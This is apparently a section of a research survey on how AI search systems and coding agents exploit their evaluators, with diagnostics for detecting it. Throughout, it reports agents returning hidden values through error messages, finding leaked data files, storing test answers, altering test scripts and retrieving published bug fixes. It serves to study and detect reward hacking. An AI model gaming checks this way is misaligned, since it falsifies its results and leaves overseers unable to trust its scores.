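Two runs used error messages to return values that the program had computed during an official evaluation. In one, the program compared about 150 packing rules on examples it generated itself and returned the ranking in an error message. No hidden data leaked, but the agent got about 150 results while using only one query from its budget. Both runs used the version that couldn't run its own tests, so the agents may simply have been making up for that missing tool.

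With no successes in 90 independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Only 30 of the runs used agents that could carry out their own experiments, and for those runs alone the upper limit is nearly 10%. The final programs' performance supports the audit's result. On newly generated scheduling cases, their delays were on average only about 0.013 worse than on the hidden cases, on a scale where a published rule scores 1, and the new cases may have been slightly harder. The agents' own experiments had improved scores on the hidden cases by 0.08 to 0.16, much more than this difference, so most of that gain was real.

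In a second experiment in the same paper, the task was to recover equations from data, and one version of the system was not supposed to see the data. In one of that version's twelve runs, an error message revealed where the evaluator kept its files. Later programs found the data, fitted the equation to them and passed the results back through error messages. The other two agents in that run then received the answer through the system's normal exchange of good programs. In six more runs, programs looked for files but did not find the data.

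Peng and colleagues responded by shortening the error messages, blocking file access and repeating all twelve runs. The main results come from these repeats. None of them obtained data, although 14 of their 3,988 submissions (0.35%), spread across half of the runs, tried to extract values from the evaluation. In the repeat of the run that had leaked, the agents found the missing constant without an exploit, by submitting one trial value after another and watching the score.

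Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the audit has limits. The programs ran as ordinary processes on the same computer as the evaluator, and the operating system enforced no barrier between them, so the audit could miss anything that left no trace in the records.

### From cases to rates

A single well-described case can prove that a kind of exploit occurs in practice. The exploit's rate per query is much harder to work out, partly because researchers repair their evaluators as they go. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, finding out why the held-out results lag behind the optimised score, and fixing the evaluator before starting a larger run.

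Repairing evaluator flaws found in a pilot is good practice, but it changes what the published run can show. Suppose an evaluator has three flaws that independent queries exploit at different rates. The researchers run a pilot of 300 queries, repair every flaw that appears, and then publish a run of 3,000 queries.

| Chance of exploiting the flaw per query | Chance that the pilot misses it | Expected exploits in 3,000 queries without repairs | Expected exploits after the pilot and repairs |
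|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three flaws | | 33.3 | 4.0 |

The published run would contain about an eighth as many exploits as the original evaluator would have allowed. Someone who took its exploit rate as typical would badly underestimate the risk of a new, unrepaired evaluator. The repairs also mostly remove common flaws, so the remaining flaws are more likely to first appear when the budget increases.

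*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as part of the search system, because any reported gain depends on how closely the score matches true quality. On this view, repairing the evaluator creates a different system, and a rate that combines queries from before and after the repair describes neither system. One of Akhbari's examples is the Automated Alignment Researcher, which searches for better AI alignment methods by repeatedly trying to raise a single numerical score. Akhbari warns that such scores often differ greatly from true quality.

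Published reports can overstate or understate how often search systems exploit their evaluators. Researchers may describe a striking exploit and leave out the uneventful runs. They may also abandon a project that exploits have ruined, or fail to notice an exploit and publish it as a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues reduce some of this bias because they try to report every problem they attempted, including failures. That helps readers judge how often AlphaEvolve succeeds, but calculating a rate of exploitation would also require a record of every exploit and every run. Peng and colleagues come closest to providing such a record. They fixed their budgets in advance, audited 13 abandoned runs along with the 90 reported ones, and disclosed the leak that led them to replace the first set of equation runs.

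None of these reports gives the number of exploits at several budgets with the evaluator kept fixed. Georgiev and colleagues varied the amount of parallel computation on one problem, with between 10 and 100 runs at each level, but they compared how quickly the runs beat the best known result. If researchers left the first evaluator unrepaired and recorded the query at which each exploit first appeared, a similar set of runs could show how the risk of exploitation grows with search budget.

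## Diagnostics that compare scores

A search often ends with a proxy score well above the true score. An exploit is one possible cause, but selection error may also inflate the winner's score, and the hidden evaluation may be harder than the visible one or use a different kind of input. These causes can occur together, but each affects the gap differently as the budget grows.

| Cause of the gap | Gap before the search | Gap as the budget grows | True score as the budget grows |
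|---|---|---|---|
| Selection error | None | Widens slowly, or faster if the search learns from its scores | Usually keeps rising |
| Exploit | Usually small | Jumps when an exploit ranks first | Falls or stops rising |
| Harder hidden test | Already present | May widen and later narrow | Rises |
| Different kind of input | Already present | Widens if the gains are specific to the visible inputs | Rises more slowly, or stays flat |

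When the hidden test is harder than the visible one, the gap between their scores can widen as programs improve, which can be mistaken for growing exploitation. Suppose each feature of a program works with probability s, independently of the others. A visible test that needs one feature passes with probability s, and a hidden test that needs two passes with probability s². The gap is 16 points when s is 20%, 25 points at 50%, and 9 points at 90%. A search that raised s from 20% to 50% would widen the gap by 9 points, even though the hidden score rose from 4% to 25%.

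A hidden score that stays flat or falls while the proxy score rises is stronger evidence of exploitation than a widening gap, because neither a harder test nor ordinary noise would be expected to cause a decline (in the normal-noise example, quality rose throughout). A decline still isn't proof, because a researcher who picks the highest point of a noisy curve will usually see lower scores after it, even if quality never changed. If ten programs are equally good and each hidden score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 6 points above the average.

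### A fresh sample

The simplest test is to score the final output again, first on the same cases and then on new ones from the same source. Suppose a program scored 90% during the search, 86% on a rerun and 80% on new cases, and its true score is 50%. Of the 40-point gap, 4 points came from luck in the run and 6 from fitting the particular cases, either by accident or by storing answers. The other 30 came from flaws that new cases of the same kind don't reveal.

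*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows that repeating evaluations can change which search method looks better. The paper compares automated searches for the best scaffold (a fixed series of language-model calls) for answering questions from AIME, an American maths contest. Each scaffold's score was an average of only three evaluations, and random sampling seemed to beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, the validation scores of all the automated methods fell, and random sampling and ShinkaEvolve were about equally likely to be the better method. On the test questions, all the searches did worse than a simple hand-designed majority vote.

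A lower score on a rerun doesn't always matter. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a search for programs that pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The search keeps a program's best score without re-evaluating it, even if the program uses random numbers. This is harmless here because a valid packing stays valid, whatever the program produces next time. Selection error matters when the score is supposed to predict how an output will perform later, as with a scaffold.

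Testing on a fresh sample doesn't reveal a flaw in the scoring code. The cache rules that misreported their memory use would have scored higher on new workloads too. A sample also stops being fresh once its result influences a later search.

### A hidden suite that combines requirements

A hidden test suite can test the same requirements as the visible suite but in combination, as *SpecBench* does. This exposes programs that store the answers to the visible tests, and programs whose features work separately but not together. It misses anything that neither suite checks.

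A gap on such a suite doesn't prove exploitation, because the suite is also harder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler using a different test suite, and the compiler had a 14.5-point gap even though nobody had optimised it against *SpecBench*. Subtracting the gap from before the search doesn't fully solve this, because the gap would change as a program improves even without exploitation, as in the example with two features. A fairer comparison is with programs that did not come from the search but have the same visible score.

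The number of tests in a suite limits how precisely it can measure a pass rate. If a program passes a fraction p of n tests drawn at random from the possible ones, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For *SpecBench*'s average of 93 hidden tests and a pass rate of 80%, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 93), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the error would take 372 tests.

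When two programs are run on the same 93 tests, only the tests on which their results differ count when comparing them. If the later program loses six tests that the earlier one passed and gains none, its score falls by 6.5 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it loses seven and gains two, its score falls by 5.4 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

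Related tests often fail together, which makes the suite less precise than its size suggests. If the tests come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the variance triples and the standard error rises to about 7 points. Averages over many tasks and runs are much more precise. A handful of tests is enough to detect a gap as large as the one for the compiler that stored its answers.

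### A second evaluator

If a second evaluator has different flaws, an output that exploits the first should score lower on the second. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to drug design. The search tried to raise a model's estimated probability that a molecule is active against a biological target. The details here come from a later reanalysis, *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022).

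Renz and colleagues split a set of known molecules into two halves and trained three models of the same type to predict the same property:

1. The optimisation model learned from the first half. The search used only its score.
2. The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
3. The data control learned from the second half.

The control scores show how much of a gain is specific to the model that the search optimised. Suppose all three scores start at 0.1, and the optimisation score rises to 0.9, the model control to 0.6 and the data control to 0.4. Of the 0.8 gain, 0.3 is specific to the optimised model, 0.2 is specific to the data it learned from, and the remaining 0.3 carries over to a model trained on different data. In Renz and colleagues' experiments, the control scores ended well below the optimisation score and sometimes fell during the search.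 They concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the model and its data, and recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin and colleagues found that the three models disagreed about high-scoring molecules even before any search took place. They tested this on a tenth of the molecules, which they had set aside, and on close variants of them. For one target, even the molecules with the highest optimisation scores (0.5 to 0.6) had data control scores below 0.2. The researchers then calculated the control scores expected of ordinary molecules with the same optimisation scores as those the search produced. The control scores of the molecules from the search did not fall below the expected range.

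This is the right kind of comparison, but the test is lenient. It compares the average score of many molecules with a range meant to contain 95% of individual molecules, and averages vary much less than individual scores. It also has no data for optimisation scores above those of any ordinary molecule, though a successful search may reach such scores. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the search could still have exploited the model.

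They also ran the search on two tasks where the models agreed beforehand, and the large gap did not appear. However, they had also changed the starting molecules, so the models' agreement may not fully explain this. Many of the molecules the search produced were still unrealistic, with features such as long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Control models don't reveal a flaw they share with the optimisation model, and here none of the models had learned to recognise molecules that chemists would reject.

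Control scores also need their own data. The original sets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so reserving half for a control weakened the optimisation model. If the search stops whenever the control score stops rising, that score is no longer fully held out.

### Renamed and reworded tasks

Another test changes details that shouldn't matter. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which were eastbound. A correct rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The evaluator checked only whether the answer gave each listed train the right direction, so a model could pass by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on.

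To detect this, the researchers renamed every train and car but left their colours and other properties unchanged. They then scored the model's original answer on the renamed trains. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. Because the same answer is scored both times, a difference between the two scores can't come from random variation in the model's answers.

This test found no such shortcuts in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, but found them in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, both trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, the test found 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. Some answers hid the list inside a rule, for example by classifying a train as eastbound if it had any one of several named cars.

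The increase with reasoning effort doesn't show an effect of query budget, because the models wrote one answer each and never saw a score. Longer reasoning may give a model more chance to think of the shortcut.

Renaming is a precise test, but only for answers that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours would pass both versions and still fail on new trains. The results also come from a single kind of puzzle, but the same idea works for some programs. Adding a comment to each test program would have changed the program's hash, so the compiler that stored its answers would have failed, while a real compiler would have been unaffected.

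Rewording a question for a language model is less precise because the model must answer again, and a lower score could come from random variation or from unfamiliar wording. Collecting repeated answers and testing a comparison model that never trained on the original questions would help separate these causes.

### Closing the loophole

If researchers suspect a particular loophole, they can close it and run the task again. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports such a test by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Each task is to fix an old bug in public software, so the correct fix is already online. Cursor's strict harness (the software that runs and scores the agent) removed the project's later history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries.

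On SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of such tasks in several programming languages, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort scored 91.2% in the standard harness and 82.0% in the strict one. Results at other settings show how this gap changed with effort.

| Effort setting of Opus 4.8 | Standard harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.15 |
| Medium | 81.87 | 77.84 | 4.03 |
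| High | 83.09 | 79.26 | 3.83 |
| Extra high | 88.86 | 80.67 | 8.19 |
| Maximum | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |

The standard score rose by 11.7 points from low to maximum effort, and the strict score rose by 7.7. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained with the loophole closed, even though the gap between the two scores nearly doubled.

The drop in score can understate how often agents use a loophole. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of tasks, and a language-model auditor judged that it had retrieved the published fix in 63% of those successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks. In the strict harness, its score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%. If the auditor was right and the restrictions had no other effect, the agent could have solved about three quarters of that 55% without retrieving the fix.

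Restrictions can also remove legitimate help, such as online documentation. They did little harm to Opus 4.6, whose score fell by less than one point on both benchmarks, but newer models may make more legitimate use of the web.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells one of the models tested, Composer 2.5, and the same article recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own CursorBench. The results support the case for a private benchmark, though they reflect poorly on Composer, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro (20.7 points) and fell from ninth to last among the 18 Multilingual results. Jain warns that the size of the gaps depends on the prompts, and that agents tried to look up fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

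For reinforcement learning, the equivalent test is a second training run with a correct evaluator. Helff and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they were rewarded. The gap between scores on the original and renamed puzzles began to grow midway through training for the model rewarded by the original evaluator, but stayed near zero for the model rewarded on renamed puzzles.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the loss of true reward more directly. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model against flawed evaluators, scores every output with an exact evaluator, and compares the resulting true reward with that of a model trained on the exact reward. This comparison is needed because the true reward might have levelled off even with a perfect evaluator. For one flawed evaluator, the loss was positive in every repeated run and statistically significant in most.

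Such a comparison doesn't show whether training created an exploit or only made an existing one more common. To find out, researchers need to sample the model before training as well as after. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the model was already writing the wrong programs before training.

### Independent samples at an equal budget

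A search's score also needs a baseline. If a researcher runs an evolutionary search 40 times and each run proposes 200 programs, the best of all 8,000 will look impressive partly because there were so many chances to get lucky. The best of 8,000 independent samples had as many chances, so the difference between the two scores shows what the search gained by building on earlier programs.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, made this comparison for three evolutionary methods on five tasks. They argue that comparing methods at equal numbers of programs is unfair, because an evolutionary search gives the language model long prompts containing earlier programs. Each new program used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, evolution was ahead of independent sampling by 5% or less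 in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about the areas of triangles, it was ahead by 23–28%.

Measuring the search budget in tokens instead of programs made less difference than the paper's title suggests. On average, evolution scored 1.09 times as high as independent sampling with equal numbers of programs, and 1.07 times as high with equal tokens. Removing an exploit made a much larger difference on a task about scheduling database transactions. One method, AdaEvolve, had scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers required programs to schedule every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

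*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows how the number of runs affected that result. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended in this exploit, so one run chosen at random would have a 5% chance of containing it, and a random set of 10 would have a 44% chance. AdaEvolve ranked first even for a single run, with an average score of 4,766 compared with 4,255 for the next method. If both exploits scored about 21,277, as the best one did, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

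Comparing methods at equal token budgets is useful for practical decisions about compute, but it gives independent sampling about six times as many queries to the evaluator. Someone who wants to know which method is more likely to exploit the evaluator per query should also compare them at equal numbers of queries.

Other comparisons also find that the value of feedback depends on the task and model. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 for each of nine maths problems, and independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three with a minimal prompt, so a fair baseline needs the same hints as ShinkaEvolve.

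Beck and colleagues found that repeatedly editing the best program so far did best on two of three maths problems and made no clear difference on the third. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain over best-of-N of about 0.12 on circle packing at 128 model calls, on a scale where the best published result is 1. On a problem that one model had nearly solved, the gain was only 0.016. Both figures use the best of several ways to divide the calls between rounds, chosen after seeing the results, which somewhat favours the search. When Oved and colleagues repeated three of their tasks with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage at equal tokens was 30%.

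Beating this baseline shows that a search used its feedback to get higher scores, but the search may have done so by exploiting the evaluator. An unusually large advantage, like AdaEvolve's, is a reason to inspect the winning program.

### Checking the proxy against experts again

The correlation with expert judgments that often leads people to trust a proxy usually comes from ordinary outputs, and it may not hold for outputs that a search has selected. In a chapter on metrics that become targets for gaming, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises watching the relationship between the measures rather than the rising score. To do this, developers can ask experts to rate a sample of outputs after optimisation, without telling them the proxy scores or which outputs came from the search.

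The correlation between proxy score and quality can be misleading, because it falls among the top-scoring outputs even without an exploit. In the normal-noise example, it is 0.71 across all outputs but only 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy score, because these outputs have similar proxy scores and noise accounts for more of the differences between them. A drop of this size would therefore not be evidence of an exploit.

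A better test is whether expert ratings are as high as the proxy scores predict. In the same example, an output's expected quality is half its proxy score, even after selection. The top 1% have an average proxy score of 3.77, so experts who could judge quality perfectly should give them an average rating of about 1.88. With 100 ratings, the standard error is about 0.07. If a tenth of the outputs were exploits of average quality, the mean rating would fall by about 0.19, which would probably be detectable. The slope of expert ratings against proxy scores is harder to measure, with a standard error of about 0.16 for the same 100 ratings.

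This check needs expert ratings of unoptimised outputs with equally high proxy scores, as in the comparison by Langevin and colleagues. Developers can generate a large pool of unoptimised outputs and have experts rate mostly the highest-scoring ones. If the search finds outputs that score higher than any in the pool, the prediction extrapolates the relationship between proxy scores and expert ratings to untested scores.

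## Diagnostics that inspect the search itself

A program can look clean even if an exploit produced its score. In one of Peng and colleagues' equation runs, hidden data leaked, and two of the three agents received the correct equation from the third. The equation would have scored well on fresh data too. Only the earlier programs and their error messages showed how the agents had obtained it.

A complete record of a search also shows which edit raised the score, so researchers can remove that edit and score the program again. Suppose an edit raised the proxy score from 60 to 90. If removing it from the final program lowers the proxy score by 30 points and leaves the true score unchanged, the gain was specific to the evaluator. If both scores fall, the edit made a real improvement. If neither falls, later code may have made the edit redundant. Removing the edit can also break code that depends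 on it, in which case both scores collapse and the result is hard to interpret. Replacing the edit with a simple version of the same step that doesn't exploit the evaluator avoids this problem.

### EvoTrace and EvoReplay

Pelleriti and colleagues collected records of this kind in a dataset called EvoTrace. It covers 121 runs of four evolutionary search frameworks, with five language models and 16 tasks (six in mathematics and ten from programming contests). For each of 10,672 programs, the dataset keeps the source code, the parent program, the prompt, the evaluator's output and what is needed to rerun the evaluator. A companion package, EvoReplay, can rerun a recorded program, change its constants, or resend its prompt to a model.

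The researchers used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, such as changing a number, fixing a bug, replacing a core algorithm, or adding or removing an external library. An edit could have several labels. In a sample of 200 edits, the first author independently chose exactly the same labels as the model for 74.5%.

Changing numbers was the most common type of edit, but other types more often raised the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that changed a library as for other edits, and about 1.6 times as high for those that made the code more efficient or replaced a core algorithm. The library result is the least certain, because it comes from only 104 edits and this was the one label on which the model and the human failed to agree well. One edit that added a library also replaced the whole algorithm, so the label doesn't show which change helped.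 None of the nine types is specifically for exploits, so an edit that stored the test answers would probably be labeled as a new component or a new algorithm.

#### Replaying, retuning and rescoring

Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether improvements were repeatable by taking 36 programs that had set a new best score and sending the prompt that had produced each one to a language model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original code, and reached a median of 76% of the original program's score. The researchers conclude that the same prompt broadly reproduces the gain.

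That conclusion is too strong, because the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain over the parent program. If the parent scored 70 and the new best scored 100, a replay that scores 76 recovers only a fifth of the gain. If the parent scored 90, the same replay is worse than the parent. In one published example, the replays reached 96% of the original score, and the researchers describe this as a return to the parent.

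Replaying the search from a particular stage could help estimate the chance of an exploit per query at that stage, which can't be estimated from the final program. If an exploit reappears in eight of ten replays, the search was very likely to find it from that point, whereas one reappearance in ten suggests more luck.

The researchers also tested whether simple tuning could replace the later part of a search. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick out adjustable numbers, and tuned these with 24 further evaluator calls per program. The score improved for 22 programs. Of the 15 they compared with the best program from the whole run, 13 matched or beat it. So on these mathematical tasks, tuning an earlier program could have achieved much of the late search's improvement. But the tuning used the same evaluator, so it could also have fitted the numbers to the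 evaluator's flaws.

For the programming contests, the researchers rescored each new best program on private tests. They then compared the starting and final programs for 30 combinations of framework and problem. Nine improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 showed no change on the private tests. Private scores for the intermediate programs can help identify which edit made the public and private scores diverge.

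A record can also show how much of a search budget goes to repetition. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added by edits had been deleted earlier in the search, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. One run deleted a cooling rate of 0.99992, restored it a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the count includes lines that differ only in a number or comment, so the share of exact repeats is lower. Even so, a search of 100 iterations may try far fewer than 100 different ideas.

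#### Removing a component

EvoReplay can also remove parts of a program, but Pelleriti and colleagues report no results from doing so. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does report a removal test. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, on which agents work for 4 to 18 hours. Agents develop against example cases, but different, hidden cases decide the result.

In two of the tasks, the agent writes a program that reconstructs three-dimensional parts from drawings or scans. All 16 programs by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol compared their reconstruction with the input and used the result to improve the reconstruction. Disabling this comparison lowered the score by 0.47 on the provided cases and by 0.26 on the hidden ones, so a little over half of its benefit carried over to the hidden cases. Disabling it also narrowed the gap between the two scores while making the programs worse, which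 is a good reason not to select programs for a small gap.

The same paper shows that a program's hidden score can fall while its visible score, measured on the provided cases, holds steady or rises. In each of 384 runs, an agent had one more hour to improve a finished program. The hidden score fell in 92 runs, and in 80 of those the visible score did not fall.

### How well AI judges detect exploits

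Long records are too time-consuming for people to read in full, so researchers usually ask a language model to look for exploits. Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4, against human annotators on individual rounds of their public-score experiment. The judge agreed with the majority human label on 197 of 214 rounds (92%), missed 15 exploits and raised two false alarms.

The share of exploits that the judge missed can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many the annotators found. The judge would have caught 85% of them if they found 100, but only half if they found 30. Only 56 of the 216 sampled rounds had several annotators, so most of the "majority" labels each came from a single annotator. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, screened every round first and passed on only suspicious ones, so the full procedure could have missed more exploits than GPT-5.4 did alone.

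False alarms could have been more damaging than misses, because one flagged round was enough to label a whole run exploitative. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per round, 26% of honest 30-round runs would be mislabeled. But Llama 3.3 70B had no flagged rounds in 102 runs, so the rate must have been much lower than 1%, at least for this agent. Missed rounds matter less in this design because exploitative runs averaged 2.7 flagged rounds each, though a miss could still make the first exploit seem to come later than it did.

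A judge's errors can distort a rate in either direction. If the judge catches a fraction c of exploits and wrongly flags a fraction f of honest runs, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f).

Suppose a judge catches 60% of exploits and flags 10% of all runs. The true exploit rate is about 14% if the judge wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, but only about 4% if it wrongly flags 8%. When exploits are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can account for most of the flags.

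#### What a 63% detection rate means

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on TRACE, a set of 268 exploitative and 249 harmless records of coding sessions. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 63%. The paper sometimes describes this as the share of exploits detected, but defines it as a macro F1 score.

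An F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of cases the judge finds). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for exploitative and harmless sessions. On TRACE's mix of sessions, a judge would score 63% if it caught 35% of the exploits with no false alarms, or if it caught 63% of them and wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless sessions. A judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%.

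GPT-5.2 reached 63% when it saw sessions in groups and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Judges were also better at identifying the kind of exploit when more of the group was harmless. This could make it harder to audit a search that has converged on an exploit, because most of its recent programs may share it. Including earlier programs from the same run would give the judge something to compare them with.

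Judges were good at recognising mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, but much worse when they had to understand the task's purpose to recognise the exploit. They sometimes cleared a session because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described its shortcut. However, the sessions were synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and three engineers reviewed them, so the scores may not carry over to real searches.

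#### Judges compared with hidden tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that judges were highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. Their agents solved 154 difficult programming problems in a folder that contained the visible test cases and the script that ran them. The hidden tests were a random 30% of each problem's original cases, up to ten.

The evidence for the judges is limited. On the 145 problems with sound tests, two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code, produced only four confirmed exploits between them. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each caught all four, with at most one false alarm each. With so few cases, a judge could still miss about half of all exploits, at 95% confidence. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so an exploit that every method overlooked would probably not have counted as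 a miss.

The next table combines the results of Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI on these 145 problems.

| Classification of the solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Exploit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial shortcut or deleted test file | 8 | 3 | 25 |

Flagging every solution that passes only the visible tests would catch two of the five exploits and wrongly flag four honest solutions. Two other exploits stored answers for so few cases that they also failed the visible tests. In the fifth, Gemini altered the test script even though its solution was correct.

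Hidden tests were far more informative in Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* than in *EvilGenie* because *SpecBench*'s combined features that the visible tests checked separately. *EvilGenie*'s hidden tests checked more of the same kind of case as its visible tests, so honest solutions that passed the visible tests nearly always passed the hidden ones too. Most of the failures *SpecBench* found were incomplete designs, which a judge looking for tampering should not flag, even if the gap between visible and hidden test scores is large. Hidden tests show whether a program works, and a judge may be able to tell whether the agent tried to avoid doing the work.

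In *OWE-Bench*, scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but only 1.3% of trials contained an attempted exploit. Almost all of that gap must therefore have other causes.

The nine remaining problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests, which sometimes accepted only one of several correct answers. Tests that reject correct work can leave an agent unable to pass without cheating. Codex stored test answers on four of these nine problems but on only one of the 145 others.

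### An audit of every trial

Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 trials on their leaderboard, which came from 14 models with eight trials per task. They counted a trial as an exploit attempt if the agent pursued the score without doing the intended engineering work, for example by altering the evaluation code, trying to recover hidden answers, or returning stored solutions to public examples.

The auditors counted an action only if the agent carried it out and its commands made the purpose clear. The agent's stated reasoning could support a finding, but the auditors never required it, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Attempts counted even if they failed or the agent later undid them. The auditors allowed agents to reuse public methods and code. They separately recorded false claims of success, searches for the benchmark itself and ambiguous cases of specification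 gaming.

Language models read every trial, and people then checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The human check removes false alarms but doesn't recover attempts the models missed, so the 1.3% is closer to a minimum than to an unbiased estimate.

The choice of what to count changes the rate considerably.

| What counts | Trials | Share of all trials |
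|---|---|---|
| Attempts that earned a nonzero reward | 8 | 0.3% |
| All attempts except ten that copied public example parts | 28 | 1.0% |
| All counted attempts | 38 | 1.3% |
| All counted attempts and 11 borderline cases | up to 49 | up to 1.7% |

Excluding the copied example parts, which the researchers consider the least clear-cut cases, also changes which model has the most attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the most under the full definition, with 11. Without those cases, Argon has eight and a weaker model, Beam 1.0, has nine.

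### Scoring runs that cheated

Researchers must also decide how to score cheating when they report a model's ability. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and passes 30 by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers leave those runs out, and 70% if it counts as success.

How cheating is scored matters even more for the time horizons reported by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring.

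METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. A range this wide is possible because success rates can fall slowly as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length lowered the success rate by 6 points, the 30-point difference in the example above would change the time horizon by five doublings, or a factor of 32.

### What a study must report

An exploit rate is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded the results of attacks on language models along with the model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. Where such details were missing, they drew only a narrower, qualitative conclusion. Studies of search need to report much the same information.

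A study first needs to record its query budget and what one query consists of. If it also records the query at which each exploit first appears, others can calculate the exploitation rate at any smaller budget.

Readers also need to know whether the agent could read or change the scoring code, test cases and expected answers. In *OWE-Bench*, a separate system graded the work with its own clean copy of the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Its number of successful exploits depends on this protection as well as the agents' behaviour, so it isn't comparable with a count from an experiment where agents could edit the tests.

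The number of runs should come with a breakdown by task. Argon attempted an exploit in 11 of its 208 trials (5.3%), but seven of those attempts came from the eight trials of a single task. Its rate was 88% on that task and 2% on the other 25 combined, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of either.

The adjudication rule should specify what counts as an exploit, whether failed attempts count, and what evidence the judge sees. Researchers should have people check a random sample of cleared runs as well as flagged ones, since checking only flagged runs can't reveal missed exploits. They should also repeat the judgments. In a reproducibility check by Deshpande and colleagues, judges gave the same verdict all three times in only about 90% of cases on average.

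Finally, a study should report whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed, and count attempts separately from successes. When Peng and colleagues repeated their equation runs with the leak closed, agents still tried to exploit it but did not succeed, so counting only successes would have suggested that the behaviour had stopped.
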